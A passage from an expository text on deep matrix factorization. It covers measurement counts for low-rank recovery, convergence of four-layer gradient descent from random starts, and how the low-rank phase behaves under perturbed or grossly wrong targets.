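The closest counterpart to that experiment is in *Compressive Sensing*, which recovers $20 \times 20$ matrices of rank 2 from exact Gaussian measurements. It uses gradient flow from a small start, with two, three or four layers. Such a matrix has 76 degrees of freedom, so no method can succeed with many fewer measurements. The three-layer and four-layer models needed close to 76, while the two-layer model needed noticeably more, though still fewer than 400, the number of entries in the matrix.

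Theory explains only part of this. For two layers, a recovery guarantee based on restricted isometry needs on the order of $\kappa^6 r^2 d$ Gaussian measurements, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value. With $d = 20$, $r = 2$ and the constant set to 1, that is 80 measurements for $\kappa = 1$ but 5,120 for $\kappa = 2$, far more than the matrix has entries.

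For three or more layers, no such guarantee exists. A theorem covers any depth if the measurement matrices commute, meaning that their order in a product does not matter. If gradient flow converges to a perfect fit, then in the limit of small initialization it reaches the positive semidefinite matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit. But at most $d$ linearly independent symmetric $d \times d$ matrices can commute with one another, and recovering even a rank-one matrix takes $2d - 1$ measurements in general. For $d = 20$, these numbers are 20 and 39.

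#### Random starts

When the whole target matrix is known, the question is whether gradient descent gets past the saddles. Earlier convergence proofs for deep products required very wide layers or special initializations, such as one with a lower loss than any rank-deficient solution. In *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent converges for four square layers from small random Gaussian weights, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the matrix. The proof requires a target whose singular values are all equal and a penalty that keeps the layers balanced.

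The method succeeds with high probability when the weights are complex, but only with probability close to one half when they are real. For example, suppose the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and $-0.1$, and the target is 1. The product is negative, and gradient flow shrinks all four weights at the same rate, so they approach the saddle at the origin without changing sign. If the last weight were $-0.01$, it would cross zero and the product would become positive, but a strong balancing penalty prevents this. Complex weights can avoid the saddle by going around zero. For matrices with a positive multiple of the identity as the target, the sign of the determinant plays the same role as the sign of the product, and a real random initialization has a negative determinant half the time.

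The proof relies on a quantity that never increases during training. Luo and colleagues could control this quantity for slightly unbalanced layers only when the depth is even, so the proof covers four layers but not three.

#### Imperfect targets

As with the coefficients of a diagonal network, gradient descent learns the strong directions of a target matrix first, so for a while the product has nearly low rank. Suppose the target has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and the product starts at one millionth of the identity. With two layers, the larger eigenvalue reaches half its final size after about $2.5/\eta$ steps, and the smaller one after about $6.9/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Greater depth separates the directions more sharply. By the time the larger eigenvalue reaches half its final size, the smaller one has grown 144-fold with two layers, but only about threefold with three.

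Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that this low-rank phase persists under a controlled perturbation of the target. They measure rank by the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one, which is $4/3$ for singular values 3 and 1. During the phase, the measured rank stays close to that of the best low-rank approximation of the true target, up to an error that depends on the size of the perturbation.

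A gross error breaks this pattern. Suppose the target is diagonal with entries 3, 1 and 0, and someone records the last entry as 100. Under squared error, the wrong entry is the largest eigenvalue and reaches half its size after about $0.09/\eta$ steps, while the largest true entry takes 27 times as long to reach half its own. Stopping early would then fit the wrong entry and miss the true ones.
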